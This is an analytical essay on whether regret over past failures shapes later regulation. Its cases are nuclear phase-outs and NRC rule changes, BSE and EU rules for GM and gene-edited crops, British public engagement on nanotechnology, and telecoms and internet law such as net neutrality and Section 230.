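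Whether the closures were worth this cost depends on how likely and how costly the accidents they prevented would have been. One plausible figure for a German accident is €200 billion, somewhat more than the Japanese government's official estimate for Fukushima. In that case, closing the reactors at €3 billion a year breaks even only if they would otherwise have had a 1.5% chance of an accident each year. The world's reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and five cores have melted in the three accidents. At that rate, the nine or so reactors that Germany had closed by 2017 would have had a yearly chance of about 0.2%, roughly a seventh of the break-even level. But if an accident in a densely populated country would cost €2 trillion, the break-even chance falls to 0.15%, and the closures look reasonable at the low estimate of their cost.

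The estimate also assumes that Germany would have built the same amount of wind and solar power without the phase-out. If the phase-out made Germans more willing to pay for renewables, the estimate is too high. Regret over Fukushima also explains only part of the policy. An earlier government had passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002, and the 2011 decision largely reversed an extension that parliament had granted the year before. Still, a government that wanted to give up both nuclear power and coal could have closed the coal plants first and avoided most of the deaths.

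*The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) examines Japan after the Fukushima accident, when the country gradually took all its reactors offline and burned imported fossil fuels instead. Electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions, so people used less heating and more of them died in very cold weather. The study estimates about 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities with 28% of the population. If the rest of the country reacted in the same way, the total would be about 4,500, more than the accident and the evacuation killed.

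This estimate holds only if people cut back because prices rose. The government was also urging people to save electricity, and some households would have turned down the heating whatever it cost. The deaths also resulted partly from how Japan charged for power, since a winter heating subsidy could have prevented some of them. Some shutdowns for inspection were clearly justified after a disaster that exposed a regulator captured by industry. The study is better evidence against keeping every reactor closed for years than against closing any of them.

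### How much should a tiny dose count?

A separate dispute is about radiation doses far below those that make anyone ill. Regulators mostly rely on the linear no-threshold model (LNT), which assumes that cancer risk is proportional to dose, all the way down to zero, so a ten-thousandth of the dose carries a ten-thousandth of the risk. The ALARA rule builds on this model by requiring people who use radioactive materials to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", even when they are already under the legal limit.

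The linear no-threshold (LNT) model is almost impossible to test directly at low doses. The US limit for a member of the public is 100 millirem a year, about the dose from ten chest X-rays. A common estimate is a 5% risk of fatal cancer per 100,000 millirem, so a year at the limit would add a risk of 1 in 20,000. About 20% of Americans are expected to die of solid cancers anyway, so a study would have to distinguish 20% from 20.005%. A simple comparison would need about a billion people in each group to do this reliably.

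The choice of model still matters, because small risks add up over large populations. If a million people each receive 100 millirem, LNT predicts 50 deaths, whereas a model with a threshold above that dose predicts none. A government deciding whom to evacuate, or how much to spend on a filter, will reach very different answers depending on the model it uses.

In a proposed rule published in July 2026, the NRC argues that ALARA has no clear stopping point. Plants differ widely in what they will spend to avoid a given dose, and they generally spend much more than the NRC's benchmark. The proposal would remove ALARA from the regulations and replace it with set actions that depend on the size of the dose. It would keep the main dose limits but allow some exceptions. In 2021, the NRC rejected petitions to abandon LNT and ALARA, saying that ALARA requires only reasonable measures. It now says that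 this description is still correct but that people have applied the rule badly.

*As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026) reports reasonable arguments on both sides of the dispute over ALARA, the rule that radiation doses be kept "as low as reasonably achievable". Kathryn Higley, who heads a national council on radiation protection, gave the example of a worker who wears a respirator and full protective clothing to avoid a low dose, and risks heat stress that could do more harm. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists replied that ALARA already permits such trade-offs and that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission should improve it. He also objected to a proposal to raise the standard for radioactive emissions from 10 to 25 millirem a year.

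The NRC's case is weaker on the dose limit for workers, which is 5,000 millirem a year. International experts recommend an average of 2,000. The NRC earlier declined to match this because actual doses were already lower, but they were lower partly because of ALARA. Removing ALARA therefore removes part of the justification for keeping the higher limit. Higley said the United States may need to adopt the international figure if it drops ALARA.

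The financial stakes also look modest. The NRC estimates in its draft analysis that the whole proposal would save industry about $9.5 million a year. Even if all of that went to the 94 or so operating reactors, each would save about $100,000, a trivial amount next to the cost of building one. The analysis leaves out benefits that the NRC could not quantify, and the agency's chairman expects companies designing new reactors to gain the most. But if the estimate is even roughly right, dose rules can hardly be a main reason nuclear power became expensive.

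Regret over an accident did not create these rules either. ALARA is about fifty years old, so it predates Three Mile Island, and the NRC's main revision of 1991 largely adopted international recommendations from 1977. The NRC admitted in 1991 that nobody had firmly established whether very low doses cause cancer, and chose LNT as a matter of policy. That choice applied the precautionary principle, the view that protective rules should not wait for full proof of harm. It is not an example of overcorrection, though people can reasonably think it was too cautious.

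### Regret over too much regulation

American politicians now mostly regret that the country didn't build more reactors. In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which required the NRC to license reactors more efficiently. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which aims to raise US nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* lists deadlines of nine months for proposed rules and eighteen months, or 23 November 2026, for final rules.

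The NRC has finished only part of this work. One final rule, from October, lets companies use the results of reactor tests by the Energy and War Departments if they explain to the NRC how the commercial plant differs from the tested reactor. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) describes another, which sets a schedule of about a year for most contested hearings. These often used to take several years. Hearings will now run during the technical review instead of after it ends.

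Larger changes are still to come. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), last updated in September, listed more than two dozen rules, about half of which were due to become final only in 2027. The radiation rule and a major overhaul of reactor licensing were both due in February. The licensing proposal is 553 pages long (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). According to POWER Magazine, the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that some rules would miss the deadline. He denied that the agency was rushing, saying that much of the technical work had been under way for over a decade.

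Some of the changes, such as the new hearing rule, are hard to object to. The rule leaves the safety standards for a licence unchanged, and longer hearings don't make reactors proportionally safer. But licensing had begun to speed up without the new rules. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) reports that TerraPower, which is developing a new type of reactor, got its construction permit in 18 months instead of the scheduled 27. It credits improvements like this to better project management and clearer communication. If better management can save nine months, the case for removing safety reviews to save time is weaker.

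Overcorrection is most worrying where the reforms reduce independent checks. An outside committee of experts has long advised the NRC on reactor safety. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), a rule announced in November will focus the committee's reviews on novel designs and important safety issues. The committee's chairman supports the change, and experts probably waste time on routine applications. But somebody has to decide which issues are important before the committee sees them, and the inquiry into Fukushima found that a regulator too close to its industry had made such decisions badly.

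It could take decades of experience to show whether the reforms go too far. Suppose that American reactors together have a 1% yearly chance of a core meltdown, and the reforms double it. The chance of ten years without a meltdown would fall only from about 90% to 82%, so regulators could infer almost nothing from a decade without one. But the savings will appear within a few years. Regulators who wait for accidents before judging the new rules will therefore probably see savings and no meltdown, even if the rules are too lax. They would learn more from near misses, workers' radiation doses and the number of faults that inspectors find.

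The target of 400 gigawatts makes this more important. If the country had four times as many reactors, each as safe as today's, we should expect four times as many accidents. To keep the national risk constant, each reactor would have to be four times safer. New designs may achieve this, but only if the reviews are good enough to confirm it.

### Does this count as lesson transfer?

All three accidents were plainly felt as failures, and after each one regulators wrote rules that cited it. Some of those rules fit better than others. The training and control-room changes after 1979 fit well, the new requirements for half-built plants were badly timed, and Germany's decision to close reactors before coal plants was probably an overcorrection. The NRC's response to Chernobyl shows that regulators can also leave their rules alone after a terrible accident when they see that its cause is absent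 from their own reactors.

These cases nearly all concern one technology, however, so they are weak evidence on whether regret over one technology spoils the rules for the next. The most relevant are those in which people applied lessons from one kind of reactor to another. Italy and Germany closed plants that did not share the design flaw or the tsunami risk behind the accidents, apparently because all were called "nuclear". New reactor designs faced a milder version of this problem because the NRC had written its licensing rules mainly for large water-cooled plants. In 2019 Congress ordered a framework that would suit other designs, and the NRC completed it in March 2026.

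But reactors share a regulator, an industry and a name, so it is easier to apply a lesson from one reactor to another than to a crop or a computer program.

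## How did food scandals shape Europe's rules for GM crops, and GM crops the approach to nanotechnology?

Histories of European regulation often link contaminated blood, sick cattle and GM soybeans. In the usual account, officials wrongly let Europeans believe that blood products and beef were safe, so people later didn't trust officials about GM crops. British policymakers then applied a lesson from the GM dispute to nanotechnology, the engineering of materials measured in billionths of a metre. The dates support some parts of this account much better than others.

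### What officials said and what happened

In the mid-1980s, France's national transfusion service supplied haemophiliacs with blood products contaminated with HIV. The French had long thought highly of their public sector, according to Vogel (2003) in *The politics of risk regulation in Europe and the United States*, and patients had little reason to doubt a state service. Critics later accused officials of screening donors badly and of delaying approval of an American blood test to benefit a French institute. Vogel links more than 1,000 deaths to these decisions. A court convicted three senior medical officials in 1992, and a former prime minister, Laurent Fabius, was later tried and acquitted.

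French ministers then became very cautious about public health. Vogel reports that they accepted nearly every recommendation from the country's new food safety agency because they feared being accused again of endangering lives. Blood and food share little relevant science, so politicians mainly carried over a lesson about blame. In 1999, for example, France cited the agency's evidence when it refused to lift its ban on British beef. *Comparing precaution in the United States and Europe* (Wiener and Rogers, 2002) reports that the EU's scientific committee unanimously disagreed and that the EU's highest court ruled against France in 2001. The ban also protected French cattle farmers, though, so fear of blame may not have been the only motive.

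The beef ban was a response to bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, a fatal brain disease that spread among British cattle through feed containing the remains of other animals. The British government acknowledged the first cases in November 1986. Its agriculture ministry had to both protect consumers and promote the food industry. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone argue in *‘Mad cow disease’ 1980s–2000* that the ministry failed at both because the two aims conflicted.

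Senior officials realised from the start that BSE might infect people. In the first half of 1987, the ministry restricted information about the disease even within the state veterinary service. In February 1988, when farmers were still selling most visibly sick cattle for food, officials recommended destroying these animals. The minister refused because of the cost and the likely effect on exports. The government gave way that June, when an outside committee insisted on the measure at its first meeting. The government did not ban cattle brains and certain other organs from food until November 1989. In between, people ate an estimated 30,000 infected cattle that were at least halfway through the incubation period.

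In May 1990, the government's scientific advisers told it that nobody could justify saying there was categorically no risk to humans. The same month, the agriculture minister, John Gummer, publicly fed a hamburger to his four-year-old daughter. In June, he told Parliament that there was "clear scientific evidence that British beef is perfectly safe".

On 20 March 1996, the British government announced that ten people had a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, and had probably caught it from BSE. A week later, the European Commission banned exports of British beef. The new disease had killed 137 British people by 2005, according to *The Contested Governance of European Food Safety* (Ansell and Vogel, 2005). By April 2015, doctors had confirmed 229 cases worldwide, including 177 in the UK and 27 in France. That is far fewer than many had feared in 1996, but the disease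 was so hard for people to catch because of luck rather than policy.

Some of the reforms that followed directly addressed what had gone wrong. Britain gave food safety to a separate agency in 2000, which removed the agriculture ministry's conflict of interest. EU leaders agreed that December to create a European Food Safety Authority, and in 2001 the EU banned meat and bone meal from all animal feed.

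In Belgium, ministers kept quiet about a food risk rather than falsely reassuring the public. Early in 1999, fat containing dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, got into animal feed. Ministers learned of it about a month before they told the public in late May. Shops across Europe removed Belgian food, two ministers resigned, and the government lost power in an election that June. Nobody has identified a victim, so the political damage had more to do with secrecy than with illness.

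### How much caution did BSE call for?

Many people saw BSE as proof that governments needed the precautionary principle. Wiener and Rogers distinguish three versions of it. Under the mildest, uncertainty does not justify inaction. Under a stronger version, uncertainty justifies action, and under the strongest, governments forbid an activity until its promoter shows that it is safe. In 1998, the EU's highest court upheld the export ban on British beef using reasoning close to the mildest version. Wiener and Rogers point out that this version doesn't specify what action governments should take.

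The options in 1988 show why that matters. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone estimate that compensating farmers for the visibly sick cattle up to then would have cost about £1.5 million. Eradicating the disease entirely could have meant slaughtering almost the whole national herd, at a cost of £12 billion to £15 billion. A measure is worth taking if

**p × H > C**

where *p* is the probability that BSE can infect people, *H* is the value of the harm that the measure would prevent if it can, and *C* is the cost. Suppose that removing sick cattle would prevent 100 deaths, and the government values each at £1 million. The measure is then worth taking if there is more than a 1.5% chance that BSE can infect people. On the same valuation, slaughtering the herd would have to save at least 12,000 lives, even if officials were certain that people could catch the disease.

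Ordinary cost-benefit reasoning would therefore have been enough for ministers to remove sick cows from the food supply, without a strong precautionary principle. The BSE crisis is good evidence for taking cheap early measures and being honest about uncertainty, but much weaker evidence for keeping a new food off the market until somebody proves it safe.

### GM rules before and after the crisis

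The EU's first law on releasing GM organisms, Directive 90/220, dates from April 1990. It required official consent for each release, whether for a field trial or for sale, after an assessment of the risks to health and the environment. Tait (2018), in *Risk Governance of Genetically Modified Crops in Europe*, calls this a "process-based" approach because whether the law covered a crop depended on how it was made. The United States took a "product-based" approach, assessing GM crops under its existing laws on pesticides, food and animal feed.

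The EU chose separate rules for GM crops in 1990, six years before the BSE crisis broke, so regret over BSE can't explain that choice. The French blood scandal became a national issue only in the early 1990s. In *Risk Governance of Genetically Modified Crops* (2018), Tait traces the regulatory difference between Europe and the United States to the 1980s, but Vogel says that the EU's standards did not differ substantially from American ones in 1990 and that the major change came after 1996. Both accounts can be true if the laws differed in form from the start but regulators' decisions diverged later.

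BSE better explains what happened after 1996. Monsanto's GM soybeans reached Europe that year, and a company official complained that they had arrived amid lingering anxiety over British beef. Vogel reports that the share of people in Britain who strongly opposed GM foods rose from 29% in 1996 to 40% in 1998. The EU stopped approving new GM crops in late 1998. By 2002, it had authorised 18 for import or cultivation, while the US Department of Agriculture had approved 50.

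In 2001 the EU replaced its directive with a stricter one, Directive 2001/18, which required assessors to consider long-term and cumulative effects and companies to monitor crops after approval. Rules on labelling and tracing GM food followed in 2003, and the EU started approving GM products again in 2004. In 2006 the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled on a complaint by the United States and others, and found that the halt in approvals had caused undue delay.

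The EU seems to have applied some lessons from food scandals to GM crops. It created its food safety authority in response to BSE and other food scares, then gave it the job of assessing GM crops. The EU had also required beef to be labelled and traced before it imposed similar duties on GM food. But the dioxin scare can't have caused the halt in GM approvals, because it came to light several months after the halt began.

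The British survey is also weaker evidence than it looks, because BSE and GM soybeans became news in the same year, and a rise in opposition between 1996 and 1998 could be a reaction to either. Surveys had recorded falling confidence in biotechnology throughout the 1990s. Austria, which didn't find BSE in its own cattle until 2001, was one of the strongest opponents of GM crops, and over 1.2 million Austrians signed a petition against them in 1997. Austrians had heard about BSE in Britain, but their opposition suggests that a country didn't need its own food scandal to reject GM crops.

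### Did Europe become more cautious in general?

Vogel sees the GM rules as part of a larger shift. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, American health and environmental rules were often stricter than European ones, but since then European rules have often been stricter. Vogel attributes the change partly to the food scandals, and also to growing political support for strict rules and the EU's expanding powers. Meanwhile, American policymakers became more reluctant to regulate, partly because some earlier rules had targeted risks that turned out to be small. If Vogel is right, regret over rules that were too weak in Europe and too strict in America helped to cause the shift.

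Wiener and Rogers dispute the general pattern. They agree that Europe was more precautionary about GM crops, climate change and hormones in beef, but they list many risks on which the United States was more precautionary, including new drugs, lead in petrol, particulate air pollution and smoking. They conclude that the particular risk matters more than the country or the period.

Rules on blood donation fit Vogel's explanation least well. Because of BSE, the United States refused blood from anyone who had spent six months or more in the UK, and Vogel notes that no European country had a similar restriction. Yet Europe had suffered from both BSE and the French blood scandal. The likely reason is that Britain would have lost nearly all its donors under the American rule, while the United States could replace the few it excluded.

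Neither side sampled risks at random, so neither can say how often each government is stricter. Wiener and Rogers show that European caution was not universal, but they don't rule out the narrower and more plausible claim that BSE affected attitudes to new food technologies.

Europe's hormone rules, which predate BSE, are a clearer example of a lesson passing from one product to another. In the 1970s, some Europeans suspected that DES, a synthetic hormone that farmers used illegally in veal, had caused hormonal irregularities in adolescents. In 1981, the EU adopted a directive against using hormones to promote growth in animals. It extended the ban to five more hormones in 1985, although a scientific inquiry had found that three of them posed no health risk. The WTO later ruled that the ban lacked scientific support.

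Even there, regret was probably not the only motive. The EU's agriculture commissioner said openly that scientific advice was not decisive, because public opinion had made the issue political. When the EU suspended the use of another hormone, which raises milk yields, officials also worried about small dairy farms and a milk surplus.

### What the companies did

GM companies also gave people reasons to be suspicious. Tait, who interviewed people in industry and government during the 1980s and 1990s, explains that most of the developers were pesticide makers whose older products had become cheap and hard to improve. Monsanto concentrated on crops that tolerated its own weedkiller, so that farmers would buy both seed and weedkiller from it. Crops that resisted insects would have needed less pesticide and might have appealed to environmentalists. But companies with large pesticide businesses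 were reluctant to promote this benefit, because it threatened their sales and conflicted with decades of claims that pesticides were safe.

Companies also bought seed firms at inflated prices, then considered using what opponents called "terminator technology" to stop farmers from saving seed. Each decision made commercial sense, but together they made it easy to argue that a few multinationals wanted to control the world's food.

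The rules may have added to the alarm. Companies at first accepted Europe's precautionary system because they expected it to reassure people and become less strict as evidence of safety accumulated. By the mid-1990s, they worried that it was instead alarming people, who wondered why a safe technology needed so much precaution. This explanation is convenient for the industry, and Tait relies heavily on interviews with companies. But ambiguity aversion could produce the same result without any scandal.

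The companies' behaviour can't fully explain the difference either, because Monsanto sold the same crops in the United States with much less trouble. Most plausibly, the two causes combined, with BSE reducing trust in officials just as an unpopular industry asked them to vouch for its products. Nobody knows how much opposition there would have been without BSE.

### What the assessments left out

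In *From Bio to Nano*, Kearnes, Grove-White and colleagues argue that Europe's rules for GM crops examined too little, whereas the complaint so far has been that Europe was too strict. They drew on 2004 interviews with ten people, including the former chairman of the committee that advised the British government on GM releases, a former industry scientist and Greenpeace's chief scientist.

The method of assessing GM products came from earlier disputes over nuclear power and agricultural chemicals. Public opposition to nuclear power in the 1970s had led British agencies to develop formal ways of estimating the chance of particular accidents. European governments adopted this approach for Directive 90/220 (misprinted in the paper as 1990/20). Experts assessed each GM product separately, looking for ways it might harm health or the environment.

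John Beringer, the committee's former chairman, said that an insect-resistant variety grown on a small share of British farmland would have little effect on insects or the birds that eat them, but that the effect could be enormous if every farmer grew such crops. No part of the system assessed the combined effect of the separate decisions. Genes from different crops could also end up in the same plant. Ten approved genes can form 1,013 combinations of two or more, but a regulator reviewing them one at a time makes only ten decisions.

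Very strict conditions on field trials could even prevent regulators from learning from them. Julie Hill, a former member of the committee, said that it had attached so many conditions that the trials gave little information about commercial farming. Despite this caution, the committee still had to guess what would happen when farmers planted the crop widely.

Larger British trials, reported in 2003, showed that effects across whole fields mattered. Fields of GM beet and spring oilseed rape supported less wildlife than conventional fields, while GM maize fields supported more. The difference came mainly from how farmers used weedkillers, not from the inserted genes. This supports the complaint that assessors looked too narrowly. It also shows that the older system was inconsistent, since farmers could change weedkiller use on conventional crops just as much without any such assessment.

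Kearnes and colleagues also found that the assessments excluded many of the public's concerns, such as corporate control of food, consumer choice and close ties between companies and governments. With no official process for discussing these, people argued about safety instead. Ministers made this worse by asking the committee whether crops were safe when the real decision was political. Beringer thought the government wanted a system that relieved it of making decisions and left scientists to take the blame.

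There is a good case that Directive 90/220 was misdirected on cumulative ecological effects. It used a method designed to assess individual accidents and chemicals, which missed effects that would appear only when many farmers grew the crops, and the EU spent four years on a revision that addressed this. Corporate control is a weaker example, because competition and patent law are better suited to it than a directive on environmental releases, and it is far from obvious that it was the main harm from GM crops. The interviews also took place years after the events, when everyone knew how the controversy had turned out.

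It is also unclear whether regret was the cause, since the drafters may have reused a familiar method. Kearnes and colleagues describe a tendency to "fight the last war", but drafters who had studied earlier disputes closely might have noticed that case-by-case assessment had not settled public disputes over nuclear waste either.

### Europe's new rules for gene editing

Tait says that extensive research since the 1980s has found no well-supported evidence of risk from GM crops to people or the environment. The British trials complicate the claim about the environment, but not the one about food safety. A cautious rule was easier to defend in 1990, when little was known, than decades later. The people who wrote it expected to learn more, but the rules became stricter even though most of the new evidence was reassuring.

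The EU's GM rules also covered techniques that barely existed when legislators wrote the rules. In 2018, the EU's highest court ruled that new methods of changing a plant's DNA fell under GM law, even if they added no DNA from another species. Older methods that use radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations remained exempt. A plant with one carefully chosen change could therefore face much stricter rules than a plant with many unknown changes.

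The EU has now changed this. According to the European Commission, Regulation 2026/1388, adopted on 17 June 2026, came into force on 16 July and will apply from 17 July 2028. It covers plants made by targeted mutagenesis, which changes DNA at chosen places, and cisgenesis, which adds genetic material from plants that could interbreed with the crop. Until the regulation applies, these plants remain under the existing GM rules. Plants with genes from unrelated species will stay under those rules afterwards.

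The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) describes two categories of these plants. Category 1 plants have a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced, and will be exempt from most GM requirements. A public database will list them, and their seeds will be labelled. Category 2 plants have more extensive changes and will still need a risk assessment, authorisation and labelling, and member states may ban their cultivation. Organic farmers may not use either category.

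*Life Sciences and Healthcare*, from the law firm Osborne Clarke, describes this as a move from regulating how developers made a plant to regulating its final genetic make-up. The move is incomplete, because Category 1 excludes any plant whose edits make it tolerate weedkillers or produce a known insecticide, however small the change. These were the main traits of the first GM crops, so the old dispute has probably influenced the new law. The British trials give some reason for caution about weedkiller tolerance, at least, though it would also apply to tolerant plants bred conventionally.

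The new law also deals with corporate control, which Directive 90/220 left out. Developers seeking category 1 status must declare relevant patents, which tells small breeders who owns a patent but does not make the licence affordable. The Commission must study how patents affect breeders and farmers, and a voluntary code will encourage fair licensing. Critics wanted more, and a statement in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) said that Parliament had failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders.

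### Consulting the public about nanotechnology

In Britain, BSE and the GM dispute convinced many policymakers that they had involved the public too late. By the time the government sponsored a debate called *GM Nation?* in 2003, many participants had already made up their minds. In *See-through Science*, Wilsdon and Willis argued for "upstream" engagement, which means discussing a technology with the public while researchers and funders can still change its direction.

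Upstream engagement responds to a problem that the technology scholar David Collingridge described. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. Later they know more, but investment and habit make change difficult. Engagement is supposed to help by bringing in many points of view before the important decisions. It can't remove the uncertainty, because the public doesn't know what effects the technology will have either.

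Nanotechnology uses materials that can behave differently at very small sizes, which makes them useful but also raises new safety questions. In 2003, a campaign group called for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials. Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon (2007), in *Moving engagement "upstream"?*, report that the British government was concerned that nanotechnology might suffer the same fate as GM food. The government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate. This is unusually direct evidence that experience with one technology shaped the approach to the next, because GM food was part of the reason for the inquiry.

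The year-long inquiry took evidence from industry, scientists, regulators and campaigners, and commissioned a survey and two public workshops. Few people had heard of nanotechnology. Survey respondents who could define it were fairly positive, while workshop participants, who had more time to discuss it, were enthusiastic about the benefits but worried about long-term risks and control. The result of an early consultation can therefore depend heavily on how the organisers ask.

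The final report, published in July 2004, made 21 recommendations on industrial uses, possible harm to health and the environment, regulation of workplaces and consumer products, ethical issues and public dialogue. Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon interviewed 24 people with an interest in the debate and found broad support for the inquiry. They also warned that officials who had once blamed controversy on the public's lack of knowledge might now blame it on a lack of engagement and assume that holding enough meetings would solve the problem.

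### Did early consultation address the main danger?

The most immediate worry about nanotechnology was that tiny particles might be toxic to people who breathed them in or absorbed them. A public meeting can persuade a government to pay for research on this, but toxicologists have to find out whether a particle damages the lungs.

The 2004 report recognised this and recommended that regulators treat nanoparticles as new substances, even when the same chemical was already on the market in a larger form. So the lesson from GM crops did not lead the inquiry to overlook toxicity. Kearnes and colleagues accepted that strict testing was crucial but wanted more public discussion of what nanotechnology was for.

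Regulation of the particles was much slower than the consultation. A 2008 experiment on mice found that long carbon nanotubes caused inflammation and lesions similar to those from asbestos fibres. EU chemicals law did not require specific safety data on nanoscale forms of substances until January 2020, more than fifteen years after the report. Early consultation did not prevent this delay, though there is no good evidence that it was the cause. Testing methods had to improve, and regulators spent years arguing over how to define a nanomaterial.

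Asbestos was a closer precedent for this danger than GM crops. Vogel notes that asbestos was killing about 2,000 French people a year, yet France severely restricted it only in 1996, nearly two decades after the United States had begun to act. Its main lesson would have been to test fibres early and limit workers' exposure. The lesson from GM crops was about trust, which was useful for avoiding a public dispute but of little help in understanding harm to the lungs.

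Case-by-case assessment had worked badly for the cumulative effects of GM crops, but it was better suited to nanoparticles. A nanoparticle's toxicity depends on its size, shape and coating, so regulators need to examine specific materials. A government that had learned from GM crops to distrust the method would have been wrong to apply that lesson to nanoparticles.

Nanotechnology never provoked a controversy on the scale of GM crops. It is hard to give early public consultation much of the credit, as its supporters might, because most people had barely heard of the technology and there was no equivalent of BSE to make them distrust it. There is also no similar country that skipped the consultation to use as a comparison.

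### The same lesson in synthetic biology

Experience with GM crops next influenced the approach to synthetic biology, in which researchers design new genetic parts and organisms. By 2009, British research funders were listing public fear as a threat to the field because of what had happened with GM. Tait observes that people also cite GM crops as a precedent for regulating synthetic biology, and considers this dangerous because Europe's GM rules imposed large costs with no corresponding benefits.

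In *The governance of science*, Tait (2010) also criticised the new emphasis on public engagement. If engagement influences research decisions without a proper weighing of risks and benefits, policy may change whenever a media campaign changes public opinion. Tait proposed "rules for engagement" that would set standards for evidence and require participants to listen to other views. The proposal addresses a real weakness, since the people who attend consultations often have the strongest opinions. But whoever sets the standards could also exclude concerns about ownership or purpose, as the early GM assessments did.

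Tait disagrees with Kearnes and colleagues about where the opposition to GM crops came from. Tait emphasises the role of campaigners and uncritical journalists. Kearnes and colleagues found that the large environmental groups were slow to act, with Friends of the Earth taking up the issue only in 1998, and were often responding to unease that already existed. If Tait is right, synthetic biologists mainly need protection from misinformation, whereas if the unease came first, they need to answer questions about who will own and benefit from their work. Officials who cite GM crops as a warning have to decide how much weight to give each explanation before they can know what lesson to draw.

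## What do lawmakers regret about the internet and social media?

European regulators made the old telephone monopolies rent their lines to rivals at regulated prices. Call prices fell quickly, so the regulators applied the same approach to broadband. *Regulating Complex and Uncertain AI Technologies* (2025), from the American free-market think tank AEI, argues that these rules suited telephones but "significantly deterred investment" in rival fibre and cable networks. It presents this as a case of attribute substitution and a warning for AI policy.

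An invented example illustrates the argument. Suppose a company is considering a €100 million fibre network that has an even chance of earning €160 million or €60 million. The average is €110 million, so the company builds it. If the company has to rent the network to rivals at cost, they will use it when demand is strong, leaving the owner with about €100 million, and stay away when demand is weak, leaving it with €60 million. The average falls to €80 million and the company doesn't build. The rule had less investment to deter when it applied to the copper telephone network, because most of that network already existed. A regulator could also fix the problem by setting a rental price that lets the owner keep €140 million or more when demand is strong, in which case the fault was in the price rather than the duty to share.

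In *Regulation and Investment in Network Industries* (2012), Grajek and Röller studied more than 70 operators in 20 EU countries and estimated that access rules had reduced investment by €16.4 billion over ten years, or about €80 million per country per year. The effect appeared only when their model allowed for regulators responding to investment. Deutsche Telekom, which had to share its network, funded the research. The study did not measure whether consumers were worse off.

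British consumers seem to have gained something from rivals' access to the network of BT, the former monopoly. Nardotto, Valletti and Verboven compared over 5,000 local areas between 2005 and 2009. Access raised the share of households with broadband by 1.4% at most, but the rivals' customers had connections about 20% faster than BT's customers did. Competition from cable, which had its own network, increased both take-up and speed by more.

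### The American version of the dispute

American regulators dropped most such sharing duties in 2003 and 2004. The later dispute was over net neutrality rules, which bar internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. To impose these rules in 2015, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) classed broadband companies as "common carriers", like telephone companies. It repealed the rules in 2018 and restored them in 2024. One commissioner, Brendan Carr, objected that nobody should regulate the internet like "Ma Bell's copper line telephone monopoly" (*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr*, 2024). The comparison was somewhat unfair, because the FCC had waived most of the telephone duties, including price controls. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, set the rules aside in *In re MCP No. 185* (2025), ruling that the statute did not allow the classification.

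Studies disagree about whether net neutrality rules reduced investment. *Net neutrality and high-speed broadband networks* (Briglauer, Cambini and colleagues, 2022) examined 32 countries and found a strong negative effect on new fibre connections. Truth on the Market's *An Inconvenient Truth* (2023) puts that effect at 22–25%. An earlier version of the study reported 45%, and the FCC had serious objections to it. Japan and South Korea adopted such rules early, when fibre already carried more than half of their broadband subscriptions, so growth there was bound to slow. The one estimate that corrected a known statistical bias found no significant effect.

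The FCC also reran an American study that had found a 22% fall in telecoms investment. With the government's revised data, the fall shrank to 6.2% and was no longer statistically significant. But the agency was defending its own rule, and the lack of a significant result doesn't prove there was no effect. Quartz's *Researcher says the FCC’s central argument for repealing net neutrality* describes another study that found no effect. The Phoenix Center, whose research the FCC had relied on for the repeal, pointed out that the study's author worked for an association of internet companies that supported the rules.

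The European sharing rules probably deterred some investment, while the case against net neutrality is much weaker. Neither is a good example of regulatory regret. European regulators reused the telephone rules because they thought the rules had worked, which suggests that success can mislead regulators as easily as failure can. Briglauer et al. found evidence of this path dependence in broadband regulation across 27 EU countries.

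### What the light-touch laws were a reaction to

Several separate worries shaped American internet policy in the 1990s. One was children's access to obscene and indecent material online, which Senator James Exon introduced the Communications Decency Act to prevent in February 1995. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024), Congress described the Act as modernising protections against obscene or harassing telephone calls. The Supreme Court struck down two of the Act's main provisions in 1997 because they restricted too much lawful speech between adults.

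Section 230 began as a rival proposal to the Act but became part of it. The brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont had sued Prodigy, an early online service, over a user's post accusing the firm of fraud. A New York court held Prodigy responsible as a publisher because it screened messages and removed some. Another service, CompuServe, had escaped liability in a similar case. The R Street Institute's *Lawmakers "Move Fast and Break Things" when Regulating Social Media* calls the result the "moderator's dilemma", since a service that tried to remove harmful posts became liable for any it missed, while one that removed nothing was safe.

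The Congressional Research Service's *Liability for Content Hosts* reports that Representative Chris Cox called the Prodigy ruling "backward". Cox writes in *Section 230* that he and Representative Ron Wyden wrote a separate bill in opposition to Exon's, and Congress later combined the two. The two main parts of Section 230 bar courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what somebody else posts and from holding it liable for removing objectionable material in good faith. Federal criminal law and intellectual property law still apply in full.

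Its sponsors therefore wanted companies to remove more harmful material, and expected them to once doing so was legally safe. The law allowed removal but didn't require it. Courts later read the first part very broadly, and one federal judge wrote in 2019 that it protected activities "undreamt of in 1996".

The third choice was the Clinton White House's 1997 Framework for Global Electronic Commerce, which set out a policy of light-touch regulation. The private sector would lead, and governments would avoid "undue restrictions". The policy was mostly a reaction to rules that did not exist yet. The White House feared that governments would tax online trade, license it or control its prices, and said that stopping them early was a strong motive. It also warned against assuming that sixty years of rules for telephones, radio and television would fit the internet.

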